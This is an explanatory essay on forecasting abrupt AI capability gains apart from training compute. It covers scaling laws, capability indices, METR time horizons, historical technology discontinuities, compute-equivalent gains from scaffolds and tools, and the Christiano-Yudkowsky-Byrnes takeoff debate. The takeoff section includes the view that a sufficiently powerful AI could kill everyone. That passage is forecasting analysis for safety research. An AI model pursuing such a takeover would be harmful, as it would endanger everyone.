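# Can sudden AI capability gains be forecast apart from compute?

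## What counts as a sudden gain that does not come from more compute?

Artificial intelligence systems improve when developers train them with more computing power ("compute") or find better ways to use the compute they have, such as a better training method, cleaner data, tools, better software around the model, or a way to put many copies of it to work on one problem. Gains from extra compute are relatively easy to project because compute depends on budgets and building plans. New ideas are harder to schedule, and some have produced abrupt gains. Forecasters disagree about whether anyone can predict those gains without looking at compute, partly because people mean different things by a "sudden gain" and at least three different things by "apart from compute".

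### From next-word prediction to a working bug fix

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, developers have the network predict each next piece of an enormous body of text, and they adjust the parameters after every batch to make the true continuation more probable. The *loss* is the average penalty for poor predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this process takes, which has 26 digits or more for the largest models.

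Loss falls smoothly but slowly as training compute grows, in regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. A common form is L = E + A / C^α, where C is training compute, E is a floor that no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. If α is 0.05, a round figure for illustration, ten times more compute removes about 11 percent of the loss above the floor, and the next factor of ten removes about 11 percent of what remains.

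The constants hold for only one training recipe, though, so changing the network's design or the data moves the curve. An essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, defines better software as whatever lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. The factor by which compute falls is called the compute-equivalent gain. Loss is also a poor guide to particular skills, since we can't tell from a predicted fall in loss whether the model will be able to repair a program.

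Suppose a shop's booking website shows some customers the wrong day because of a fault in a function that converts between time zones, somewhere in a few hundred files. A model fresh from pre-training, given a customer's complaint, may continue it with a second complaint, since that is what often follows a complaint on the web. After post-training, which covers all later training that shapes the model for use, it responds with an answer instead. It offers a plausible corrected function, but it has no access to the shop's code and has to guess what anything is called. A reasoning model, which developers have trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before answering, might notice that its first idea fails when the clocks change in March. This reasoning takes extra inference compute, the operations performed each time someone uses the trained model, but it does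 not let the model open the shop's files.

A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model: prompts, tools, memory and a control loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. Together, the model and scaffold form an agent. In a multi-agent system, several instances share the job, so that one searches the files, another writes the fix and a third reviews it. The scaffold doesn't change the model's parameters. The loop matters because agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

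Post-training enhancements, such as tools, prompts, scaffolds, choosing among several answers and extra fine-tuning data, can have a large effect on a model's score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments: 62.7 percent with the benchmark's neutral harness and 99.9 percent with one that rival developers cannot use. Which figure describes the model depends partly on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to perform as well as it can.

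### Measuring a jump

A jump is progress well above what the earlier trend predicted, and the natural unit for it is years of progress at the earlier rate:

jump in years = (observed result − predicted result) / earlier gain per year

Suppose the best score on a test has risen by 4 points a year and now stands at 50. On that trend, next year's best score would be 54. If a new system scores 66 instead, it is 12 points above the trend, which at 4 points a year is a jump of three years. For quantities that grow exponentially, we can count doublings instead of points. If something doubles every six months and stands at 1, the trend puts it at 4 a year later. If it reaches 16 instead, it has grown sixteenfold but is only two doublings above the trend, which is a jump of one year.

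Whether a gain counts as sudden depends on the trend line it is compared with and the period over which it is measured. Epoch AI fitted lines to the best models at each date and found that reasoning models advanced by 14 index points a year from September 2024, against 6 a year for models without reasoning training. A steady climb of 14 points a year would be a third of a year ahead of the 6-point line after three months and four years ahead after three years, without any sudden jump. Anyone who claims a jump therefore needs to give the period over which it occurred, because otherwise a sudden break looks the same as a faster trend.

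The choice of measure matters even more. According to Epoch AI, single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is a reason to combine them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, estimating their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them. A model gets a higher index if it does better on harder benchmarks. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the units by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

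Epoch AI also converts the index back into expected scores. For each benchmark, the result is an S-shaped (logistic) curve that is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top, so a benchmark score can jump while the index rises steadily. For example, if a benchmark's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6 × (ECI − 160))) and the index rises by 7 points every half-year, the score goes from 0.1 percent at an index of 149 to 8 percent at 156 and 86 percent at 163. A straight line through the first two scores predicts about 16 percent for the third, which puts the actual score more than four years ahead of that trend, even though the index rose at a constant rate. Real scores also rise steeply. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano has an index of 138.8 and scored 8 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini, about three points higher on the index,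 scored 19 percent.

If the benchmark tests something people need, going from 8 to 86 percent matters regardless of how the index changes. An index can understate a gain, since a big advance in one narrow skill hardly changes a score that combines 41 benchmarks.

METR's time horizon, the other widely used measure, has a more concrete unit. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the humans took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks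 of roughly that length it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR also picks and adjusts a scaffold before each test, so a time horizon describes a model together with its scaffold.

The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon need not reflect the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model whose horizon passes through the 2-to-30-minute range will seem to improve suddenly when its ability has risen only a little.

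The ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, equates one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon with about five ECI points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double roughly every 4.3 months, close to the four months that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's original plot. Naam objects that both measures are far removed from ordinary work. He reports that models reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and, after his own adjustments, about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times shorter than the benchmark-based estimates. METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, appeared with longer and more open-ended tasks, including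 one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. So for now, a jump on either measure mainly reflects improvement on work that a computer can mark.

### Three meanings of "apart from compute"

In the booking website example, suppose a new scaffold lets the model draft fifty fixes for a bug, run the tests on each and keep one that passes. The model then repairs a larger share of bugs. Does this count as a gain that does not come from more compute?

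If only training compute has to stay fixed, a gain made without any training counts. A gain from a newly trained model can count too. Epoch AI points out that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, does far better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with about the same training compute.

The answer is less clear if both training and inference compute have to stay fixed. Fifty drafts take about fifty times as many operations as one. A fair comparison would give the old setup the same number of operations, perhaps as one very long chain of thought, and some of the advantage might disappear. The gpt-oss comparison has a similar problem, since gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and GPT-3 answered immediately. The two Astra scores show a gain at fixed training compute. To show one at fixed inference compute as well, a tester would have to use the same number of operations under each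 harness.

The strictest meaning also counts **the compute spent on finding the method**. If the developer tried two hundred scaffolds on thousands of bugs before settling on this one, the compute for all those runs counts. The Epoch AI essay describes two ways this compute gets overlooked. The first is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of BERT, an older language model, with 3 percent of BERT's training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold reduction if one counts only the small model, but the total for both models is 103 percent. The second is leaving out experiments. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale, so developers need large test runs to find out which ones work.

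Whether a gain counts as coming from more compute can depend on the definition chosen, as a case from late 2026 shows. METR investigated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and estimated that the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause. But training compute could have kept growing at its earlier pace, and METR's statement does not cover the compute used in experiments. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be right if the extra money went into experiments, data and staff. METR's *Independent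 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

### What a forecast can claim

A forecaster can predict that a gain will come, how large it will be, and when it will come. For example, someone might predict that better scaffolds will make models good at fixing bugs, that they will raise the share of repaired bugs from 20 percent to 50, and that this will happen by the end of next year. People tend to treat these as one forecast, and to remember the forecaster as right if any part came true.

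Predicting that a gain will come is easier than predicting its size or date. In a field that moves this fast, a prediction with no size or deadline can hardly fail, so it deserves credit only if it names a mechanism that others doubted. Predicting the size requires a unit and some record of how much similar techniques have added before. The date may be the hardest to predict without reference to compute. A scaling law and a construction schedule together give a size and a date for gains from compute, but new ideas have no such schedule. The reasoning models of 2024 are the obvious test, and a forecaster may well have been right that they would come but wrong about when.

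Trend lines, by contrast, give a size and a date but no mechanism. Epoch AI fitted its line to leading models released up to June 2026. Extended to 3 September 2026, the line gives an index of 165.3, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Such a line cannot predict a jump, but it provides a baseline for recognising one. The top of the interval is 5.5 points above the line, which rises 14 points a year, so a new model could be nearly five months ahead of trend and still fall within the interval.

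## How often has technology jumped, and why do people expect AI to?

A trend line doesn't predict jumps, so one fallback is to ask how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years looking for sudden leaps in the history of ships, bridges, explosives and much else, hoping to learn whether AI is likely to make one. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) collects the results, which give a rough idea of how often technologies jump and a better idea of why. The people who argue hardest about AI mostly reason from what causes jumps.

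### Thirty-eight trends

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, some came from readers, who could earn a bounty for a good suggestion, and others came from searching Google Images for graphs that looked abrupt. For each suggestion they tried, the researchers looked for a measure with usable historical data, such as how much cotton one worker could gin in a day. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

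The researchers measured the size of each jump by calculating how many years of progress at the earlier rate the new record represented, then subtracting the years that had passed since the previous record. Estimating the earlier rate took some judgment, because they had to decide whether past progress looked linear or exponential and where the current trend began.

Superconductors show how much can depend on that choice. These are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and warmer is better. The record stood at 4.2 kelvin in 1911 and 35 kelvin in 1986, an average gain of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic reached 93 kelvin, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts as a jump of 140 years:

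(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140

The researchers start a new period in 1986 and put its rate at 5.7 kelvin a year. Measured against that rate, the same 58 kelvin would be a jump of about nine years, too small for their list. The accepted theory would not have helped a forecaster either, because physicists took it to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. Anyone who trusted it in 1985 would have predicted almost no further gain.

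Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred years. In total, 63 separate events produced 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of which were more than a hundred years. Many of these jumps appeared in patchy data, where almost any new point would have looked odd, so the researchers also judged whether each jump was a clear break from an established trend. Only ten events produced a clear jump of more than a hundred years.

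### What caused the big ones

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, goes through the ten events and their likely causes. Six of them show the range:

| Event | Measure | Jump (years) | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
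| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 | Aeroplanes' range finally reached the width of the ocean |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 | A new source of energy and a huge budget |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 | Rockets' range reached the width of the ocean |
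| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

The other four were the Pyramid of Djoser, a second telegraph cable, a German gun that shelled Paris in 1918 and the George Washington Bridge.

Nuclear weapons come closest to the popular idea of a breakthrough. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. Early nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to exploit it.

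The flight and the missile came about differently. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count towards the record until they could cross the Atlantic in one hop. Once their range reached about 1,600 miles, the first non-stop crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross at all, and the first to do so was bound to be far faster than any aeroplane. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* concludes that someone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted this jump. They would also have had a fair idea of its size and, by extending the rocket trend, its date. This is the collection's most encouraging case for forecasting jumps, though a forecaster would have needed to know both the trend in rocket speeds, which the record didn't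 show, and the speed needed to cross the Atlantic.

Some big jumps in technology were nearly useless. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and apparently never filled its cargo holds. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month.

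The two AI trends in the collection were smooth by these standards. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs improved so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

### From history to a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one clear jump of over a century. The researchers looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped, so this share is not the chance that a typical technology jumps. If 20 of every 1,000 trends contained such a jump, and people suggested 12 of those along with 26 smooth trends by mistake, a study of the 38 suggestions would find jumps in 32 percent of them when the true rate was 2 percent. AI Impacts therefore treats its figure as a loose upper bound.

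In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a forecaster tried to get around the problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't choosing them for sudden leaps. After reading about each one, the forecaster judged that 12 had made a big leap and guessed that four of those, or 8 percent of the list, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. The sample is better than AI Impacts', but the measurements are weaker because they rely on one person's impressions instead of calculated trends. The forecaster then raised the figure to 30 percent for AI, but admitted that the adjustment wasn't principled.

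I would not lean on either number for AI, even with the selection problem fixed, because the yardstick is too coarse.

METR's time horizon has recently doubled every four months. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. Around the time of GPT-3, the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. One commenter on the essay calculated that a secret trillion-dollar project then would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend in training compute, and AI Impacts would not have recorded it as a jump. A leap of two years would upend the AI industry, but neither study measured how often leaps of that size happen.

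### Does a worse version always come first?

The best-known argument about sudden progress in AI is between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI for more than two decades. It continues an older debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in arguing that progress will be gradual.

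In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. That version should also be almost as useful. By the time an extremely powerful AI arrives, then, its predecessors will already have transformed the economy, and the last step will be modest. Christiano therefore predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. By the same reasoning, early versions of a new training method or a new way of organising agents will work badly, people will improve them, and the best available systems will get better in small steps.

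Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions of a technology come first, but denies that they have to be almost as useful (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He points out that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but produced very little. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added only a little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go. An AI with 19 of the 20 insights it needs might therefore do almost nothing of interest until someone supplies the last one.

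Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump to a rise in investment. Individual programmers had written the earlier Go programs, and then a large laboratory took up the problem. He thinks the jump equalled a few years of progress, and that nobody could repeat it in an industry that had already invested trillions. Yudkowsky then gave an example of a jump that didn't depend on investment, in which an AI system doesn't work until its builders learn about batch normalisation, a trick that keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a workable range. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time. He doesn't expect it to happen to the world's best systems, because he thinks their builders have already found the easy gains.

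This is the main crux for gains that don't come from compute. Heavy spending makes it less likely that a large, easy improvement goes unnoticed, but researchers could still find one that nobody had thought of. Superconductors count somewhat against Christiano's view, since physicists had 75 years to find ones that work at higher temperatures before they discovered the ceramic ones. But that field never had nearly as much money or as many people as AI has now.

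### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a jump in AI is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Natural selection had time to add only a modest number of genes between our common ancestor and us. Those few changes produced an animal that can build nuclear plants and spaceships, although its ancestors were selected for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other. He concludes that some small change to a chimp-like mind must open up a huge range of new abilities at once, and that AI developers might stumble on something similar. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an older, more cautious version of the argument, in which the gap only "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence.

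Christiano replies that evolution selected chimps for survival and reproduction, not usefulness. A quantity that isn't being optimised can change abruptly while the optimised one changes smoothly. AI developers optimise for usefulness, so if general reasoning helps, they will build it in as early as they can, even in a crude and expensive form. The AI equivalent of a chimp will therefore already be fairly useful.

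AI Impacts' data somewhat support this reply. The 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Such features are usually not the main goal, so people put less effort into maximising them. The categories were loose, though, and AI Impacts leaves open whether direct effort makes a trend smoother.

Yudkowsky partly agrees. He expects the path to look somewhat different when people aim for generality, and he finds it plausible that the first general AI will be less sophisticated than a chimp's brain. But he objects that Christiano explains away the one known case and then returns to smoothness as the default, without showing why the new curve should be smooth. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* narrows the dispute to whether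 human engineers would overlook AI's equivalent of the simple changes to chimps that had large effects, since such changes almost certainly existed.

The comparison also fails to separate ideas from compute. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimp's, so some of the gain may have come from more hardware. Even if Yudkowsky's interpretation is right, it shows only that a jump is possible, and gives no way to work out how large a jump in AI would be or when it would happen. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, reports only a slight shift toward expecting a very fast takeoff. It also notes that Christiano's "slow" takeoff is much faster than anything in mainstream forecasts.

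### A new algorithm that needs little compute

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, described the missing insight more specifically in his 2025 essays *Foom & Doom*. He doubts that large language models will lead to superhuman AI. In his view, the human cortex runs a fairly simple, general learning algorithm that nobody has fully worked out, and an AI built on the same principles would need far less training compute than today's leading models. He expects early versions to look unimpressive, but thinks a little more research could then take them well past human ability on existing chips. A forecaster who tracked only compute would get no warning.

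The brain is good evidence that some such algorithm is possible, but much weaker evidence about how many separate ideas engineers still lack. The suddenness of the jump depends on that number. If ten are missing and each one helps a bit, progress could be gradual. Language models might also reach superhuman ability first, or do the research that uncovers the new algorithm. In either case, powerful AI would have changed the world before the jump happened.

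Christiano raised another objection in the 2021 exchange. He granted that a new technology can produce a giant leap if it improves faster than the established one and people ignore it until it is far ahead, but he bet that people would switch while it was still slightly worse. Byrnes therefore has to explain why investors would neglect the early versions. One possible reason is that a method could stay obscure for a long time if it did worse than language models at everything customers pay for.

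### What would each of them expect to see first?

Christiano made the more specific predictions. He expected AI to become useful gradually in each field, with poor coding assistants followed by slightly better ones, and to move slowly through the range of human ability on many tasks. He suggested that annual income from Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, would quickly reach some level below $10 million and then double every year. He also thought AI would double the overall speed of AI research well before any explosive growth.

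Yudkowsky's forecast for the same period was much looser. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap within two. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep the world economy near its usual growth rate until a sufficiently powerful AI arrived and killed everyone. Christiano objected that someone who predicts so little in advance can't later claim that events proved him right. That objection seems fair. Yudkowsky answered that his confident claims are about a later stage, after AI has passed the threshold.

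They also struggled to agree on a test. Christiano proposed tracking how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls, which is close to the compute-equivalent gain. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. Income from Codex was also a flawed measure, because slow adoption could hide a jump in ability and competition could push earnings far below the tool's value.

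Past AI progress didn't settle the matter. Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 as surprises for gradualists, while Christiano thought Yudkowsky's outlook fit the years 2015 to 2020 poorly. GPT-3 could seem to support either view. Commenters on *A prior for technological discontinuities* mostly agreed that GPT-3 had continued existing trends in predicting text, but one pointed out that a model can be on trend by that measure and still jump in something like writing code.

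The faster climb of reasoning models since 2024 seems to fit Christiano's view better, at least on Epoch AI's index, where a steeper trend followed a new method. It is weak evidence against Yudkowsky or Byrnes, because they expect the jump only after AI passes a threshold it may not have reached. Christiano's view is easier to refute. He would be wrong if a small group with a cheap, neglected method suddenly overtook the leading laboratories. If language models surpassed human researchers across the board through a series of small improvements, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes. It is harder to say what evidence would change Yudkowsky's mind before AI reaches the threshold.

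## How is the gain from a tool, prompt or scaffold measured?

To forecast the size of a gain, we need a unit that works across different tests. If a calculator adds ten points on a maths test and a web browser adds ten points on a quiz, the scores don't tell us which one helped the model more. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to solve this by converting each improvement into training compute. For each of several techniques applied to a finished model, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the estimates were above 5, and many were above 20.

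The conversion works tolerably for models that answer exam questions, but it mostly breaks down for agents.

### From a score to a ratio

The calculation has four steps:

1. Test a model trained with compute C, without the technique, and call its score p.
2. Test the same model with the technique, and call the new score p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to score p*.
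4. Divide: CEG = C′ / C.

Suppose a model scores 40 on a test by itself and 55 with a calculator. If a model from the same family needs five times the training compute to score 55 without one, the calculator has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5 on that test. People often measure training methods instead by how much they reduce the compute needed for the same performance. The two measures give the same number only if the technique helps equally at every scale.

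The third step is the most difficult because it requires larger models built to the same recipe, each with a good balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it. Such a case gives a lower bound on the gain, because matching the small model without the technique would take at least as much compute as the larger model used, and perhaps far more.

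Toolformer, for example, fine-tuned a model called GPT-J to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. Training GPT-J had taken about 1.5 × 10²² operations. The fine-tuning covered about 262 million tokens (words or pieces of words). At the usual six operations per parameter per token, it took about 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 0.1 percent of the original training.

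Toolformer has 6.7 billion parameters. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train:

CEG > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

On question answering, Toolformer beat a model with seven times its training compute, so its CEG there was at least 7. On translation, it showed no significant improvement even though it could call a translation system, so its CEG was about 1. The twentyfold figure is also less reliable than it looks because GPT-3 and GPT-J come from different families, and some of the gap could reflect differences in their design or training data.

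### The values of 2023

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five classes. These are some of their estimates:

| Class | Technique | CEG | Fine-tuning cost (share of training compute) | Inference cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Tools | WebGPT, which uses a web browser | Over 13 on long-form questions | 0.01% | 1 |
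| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 |
| Solution choice | A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200 |
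| Data | Explanations written by a larger model | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |
| Data | InstructGPT, trained on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | 1 |

These numbers are for techniques from 2020 to 2023, many of them tested on GPT-3 or models of similar age. Adding the same techniques to a model today is unlikely to produce the same gains, because a technique becomes part of the baseline once developers build it into the model. InstructGPT's training was already standard by the time of the survey, and reasoning models now write out a chain of thought by default.

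The compute figures may be less out of date. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute, which let many people improve a leading model they could not afford to train. But the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) leaves out inference compute, which rose 200-fold for the system that picks the best of 100 solutions.

The measure also omits human labour. In a later version of that method, people checked every step of the model's reasoning instead of just the final answer. The fine-tuning took about 0.001 percent of the training compute, but it needed 800,000 human labels, which would take more than 1,100 hours even at five seconds each.

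### A lower bound can still be too high

Some of Davidson and colleagues' choices pushed their estimates up, even though the repeated "over" in the table makes the figures look cautious. Where a benchmark offered several pairs of models to compare, they generally kept the pair with the highest ratio. They also relied on the papers that introduced the techniques, and researchers have an obvious reason to test a new technique where it works well.

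Chain of thought is the clearest example. The estimate of 9 came from PaLM, a family of models all trained on 780 billion tokens. On two maths tests, asking the 62-billion-parameter model to reason step by step helped more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter model, which used about nine times the training compute. But the larger model was trained on too little text for its size, so it was weaker, and easier to match, than a well-trained model with the same compute would have been.

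Davidson and colleagues then repeated the estimate with a different family of models, which they expected to be better trained. The CEG fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets, partly because the tests involved less maths. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05, even though chain of thought helped most on that dataset.

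Neither 9 nor 1.5 would have helped much in predicting what came next, because both measure the gain from adding a prompt to the models of the time. Developers later trained models to reason at length, and a forecaster who had rated the idea as a gain of 1.5 would have badly underestimated it.

A high CEG can also mean that extra compute barely raises the score on a particular test. If the score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in training compute, a technique that adds g points has a CEG of 10^(g/s). A six-point gain therefore gives a CEG of about 2 on a test where s is 20, and 1,000 on a test where s is 2.

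Some of the survey's more extreme figures arose this way. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with perhaps ten times the training compute. LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent, which at the same rate equals a 10^(39/15)-fold, or about 400-fold, increase in training compute. That estimate extends a line through two models well beyond the better one. For Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific text, a similar calculation gave a 1.2 million-fold increase on one maths test. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these values implausibly high.

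### Why agents break the method

For most agent tasks, the third step of the calculation can't be completed. In the booking website example, a model with no scaffold will almost never repair the bug, however much compute went into its training. If the scaffold raises the success rate from zero to 40 percent, no value of C′ would bring the bare model to 40 percent, so there is no ratio to calculate. Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for several of the scaffolds they reviewed, including agents that played Minecraft or planned and ran chemistry experiments.

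The gain from LATS could be estimated because one of its tests, HumanEval, requires only short functions, which a model can write without a scaffold. But whether LATS was worth more than a tenfold increase in compute depends on which GPT-4 score we use. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos list four published HumanEval scores for GPT-4 without a scaffold: 67, 80, 82 and 87 percent. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9 percent, clearly above the first three and about equal to the fourth. The tenfold difference in training compute between the two models is itself a guess, since OpenAI had not published the figure for either.

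One way to avoid a baseline of zero is to compare two scaffolds on the same agent tasks. Davidson and colleagues suggested this, but found little data for it in 2023.

### An attempt at a trend

A list of past gains gives no dates. In March 2024, Lifland and colleagues tried to turn the sizes of those gains into a rate of improvement, as part of risk assessment work for the organisation SaferAI. They wanted to know how much more dangerous a model might become after its developer released it openly or someone stole it, as outsiders found better ways to use it.

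First they adjusted each CEG to fit an imaginary "average task". They estimated WebGPT's CEG at about 20 on question answering, for example, and gave that a weight of two-fifths, which reduced it to 8. They then estimated how much each new technique added to earlier ones of the same class. They rated Toolformer at 7 but thought it overlapped heavily with existing tools, so they raised 7 to the power of 0.3, which is about 1.8, and multiplied the running total for tools by the result, taking it from 9 to 16.

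To combine the five classes, they ranked the totals from largest to smallest and gave each one less weight than the one before:

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

They set M, their composability constant, at 0.6. If M were 1, the gains would multiply in full, and if it were 0, only the best class would count. With M at 0.6, the total grew about tenfold a year. They considered any value from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, and that range gave growth of fourfold to fortyfold a year.

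The constant M, which nobody had measured, affects the total even more than the trend. By October 2023 their running totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. With those totals, the formula gives a combined CEG of about 1,200 if M is 0.3, about 45,000 if it is 0.6 and about 2.4 million if it is 0.8.

Lifland and colleagues concluded that the data were insufficient and asked readers not to take the tenfold rate too seriously. Few papers had tested several techniques together. They had expected LATS to replace a simpler agent called ReAct, but on HotpotQA the two appeared to combine almost perfectly. Newer techniques also tended to use more inference compute, which accounted for part of the apparent trend. The gains must also have a ceiling, since no scaffold could plausibly make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

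They also became less confident in the CEG as a unit. They wrote that it would probably be very hard to get a future GPT-6 without internet access to beat a GPT-4 that has it on tasks that require acting online. They recommended running experiments on fixed models and tracking raw performance instead of the CEG. That seems right to me for agents, although it brings back the original problem of comparing scores from different tests.

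### METR's test of a fixed model

METR published a roughly similar experiment in the same month. It used 195 tasks in 12 groups, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game, estimating unfamiliar quantities and answering hard science questions with a browser. Agents could use up to 500,000 tokens on each task, by which point their success rates had levelled off.

METR first compared models using the same simple scaffold, which let them run commands and Python code and do little else. With the raw version of GPT-4, which had only been pre-trained, the agent succeeded on 5 percent of tasks (±2 points). With the post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023, it succeeded on 30 percent (±6 points). METR's staff had added an example of agent behaviour to the raw model's prompt, but they spent only a day or two on this and thought more effort would have narrowed the gap.

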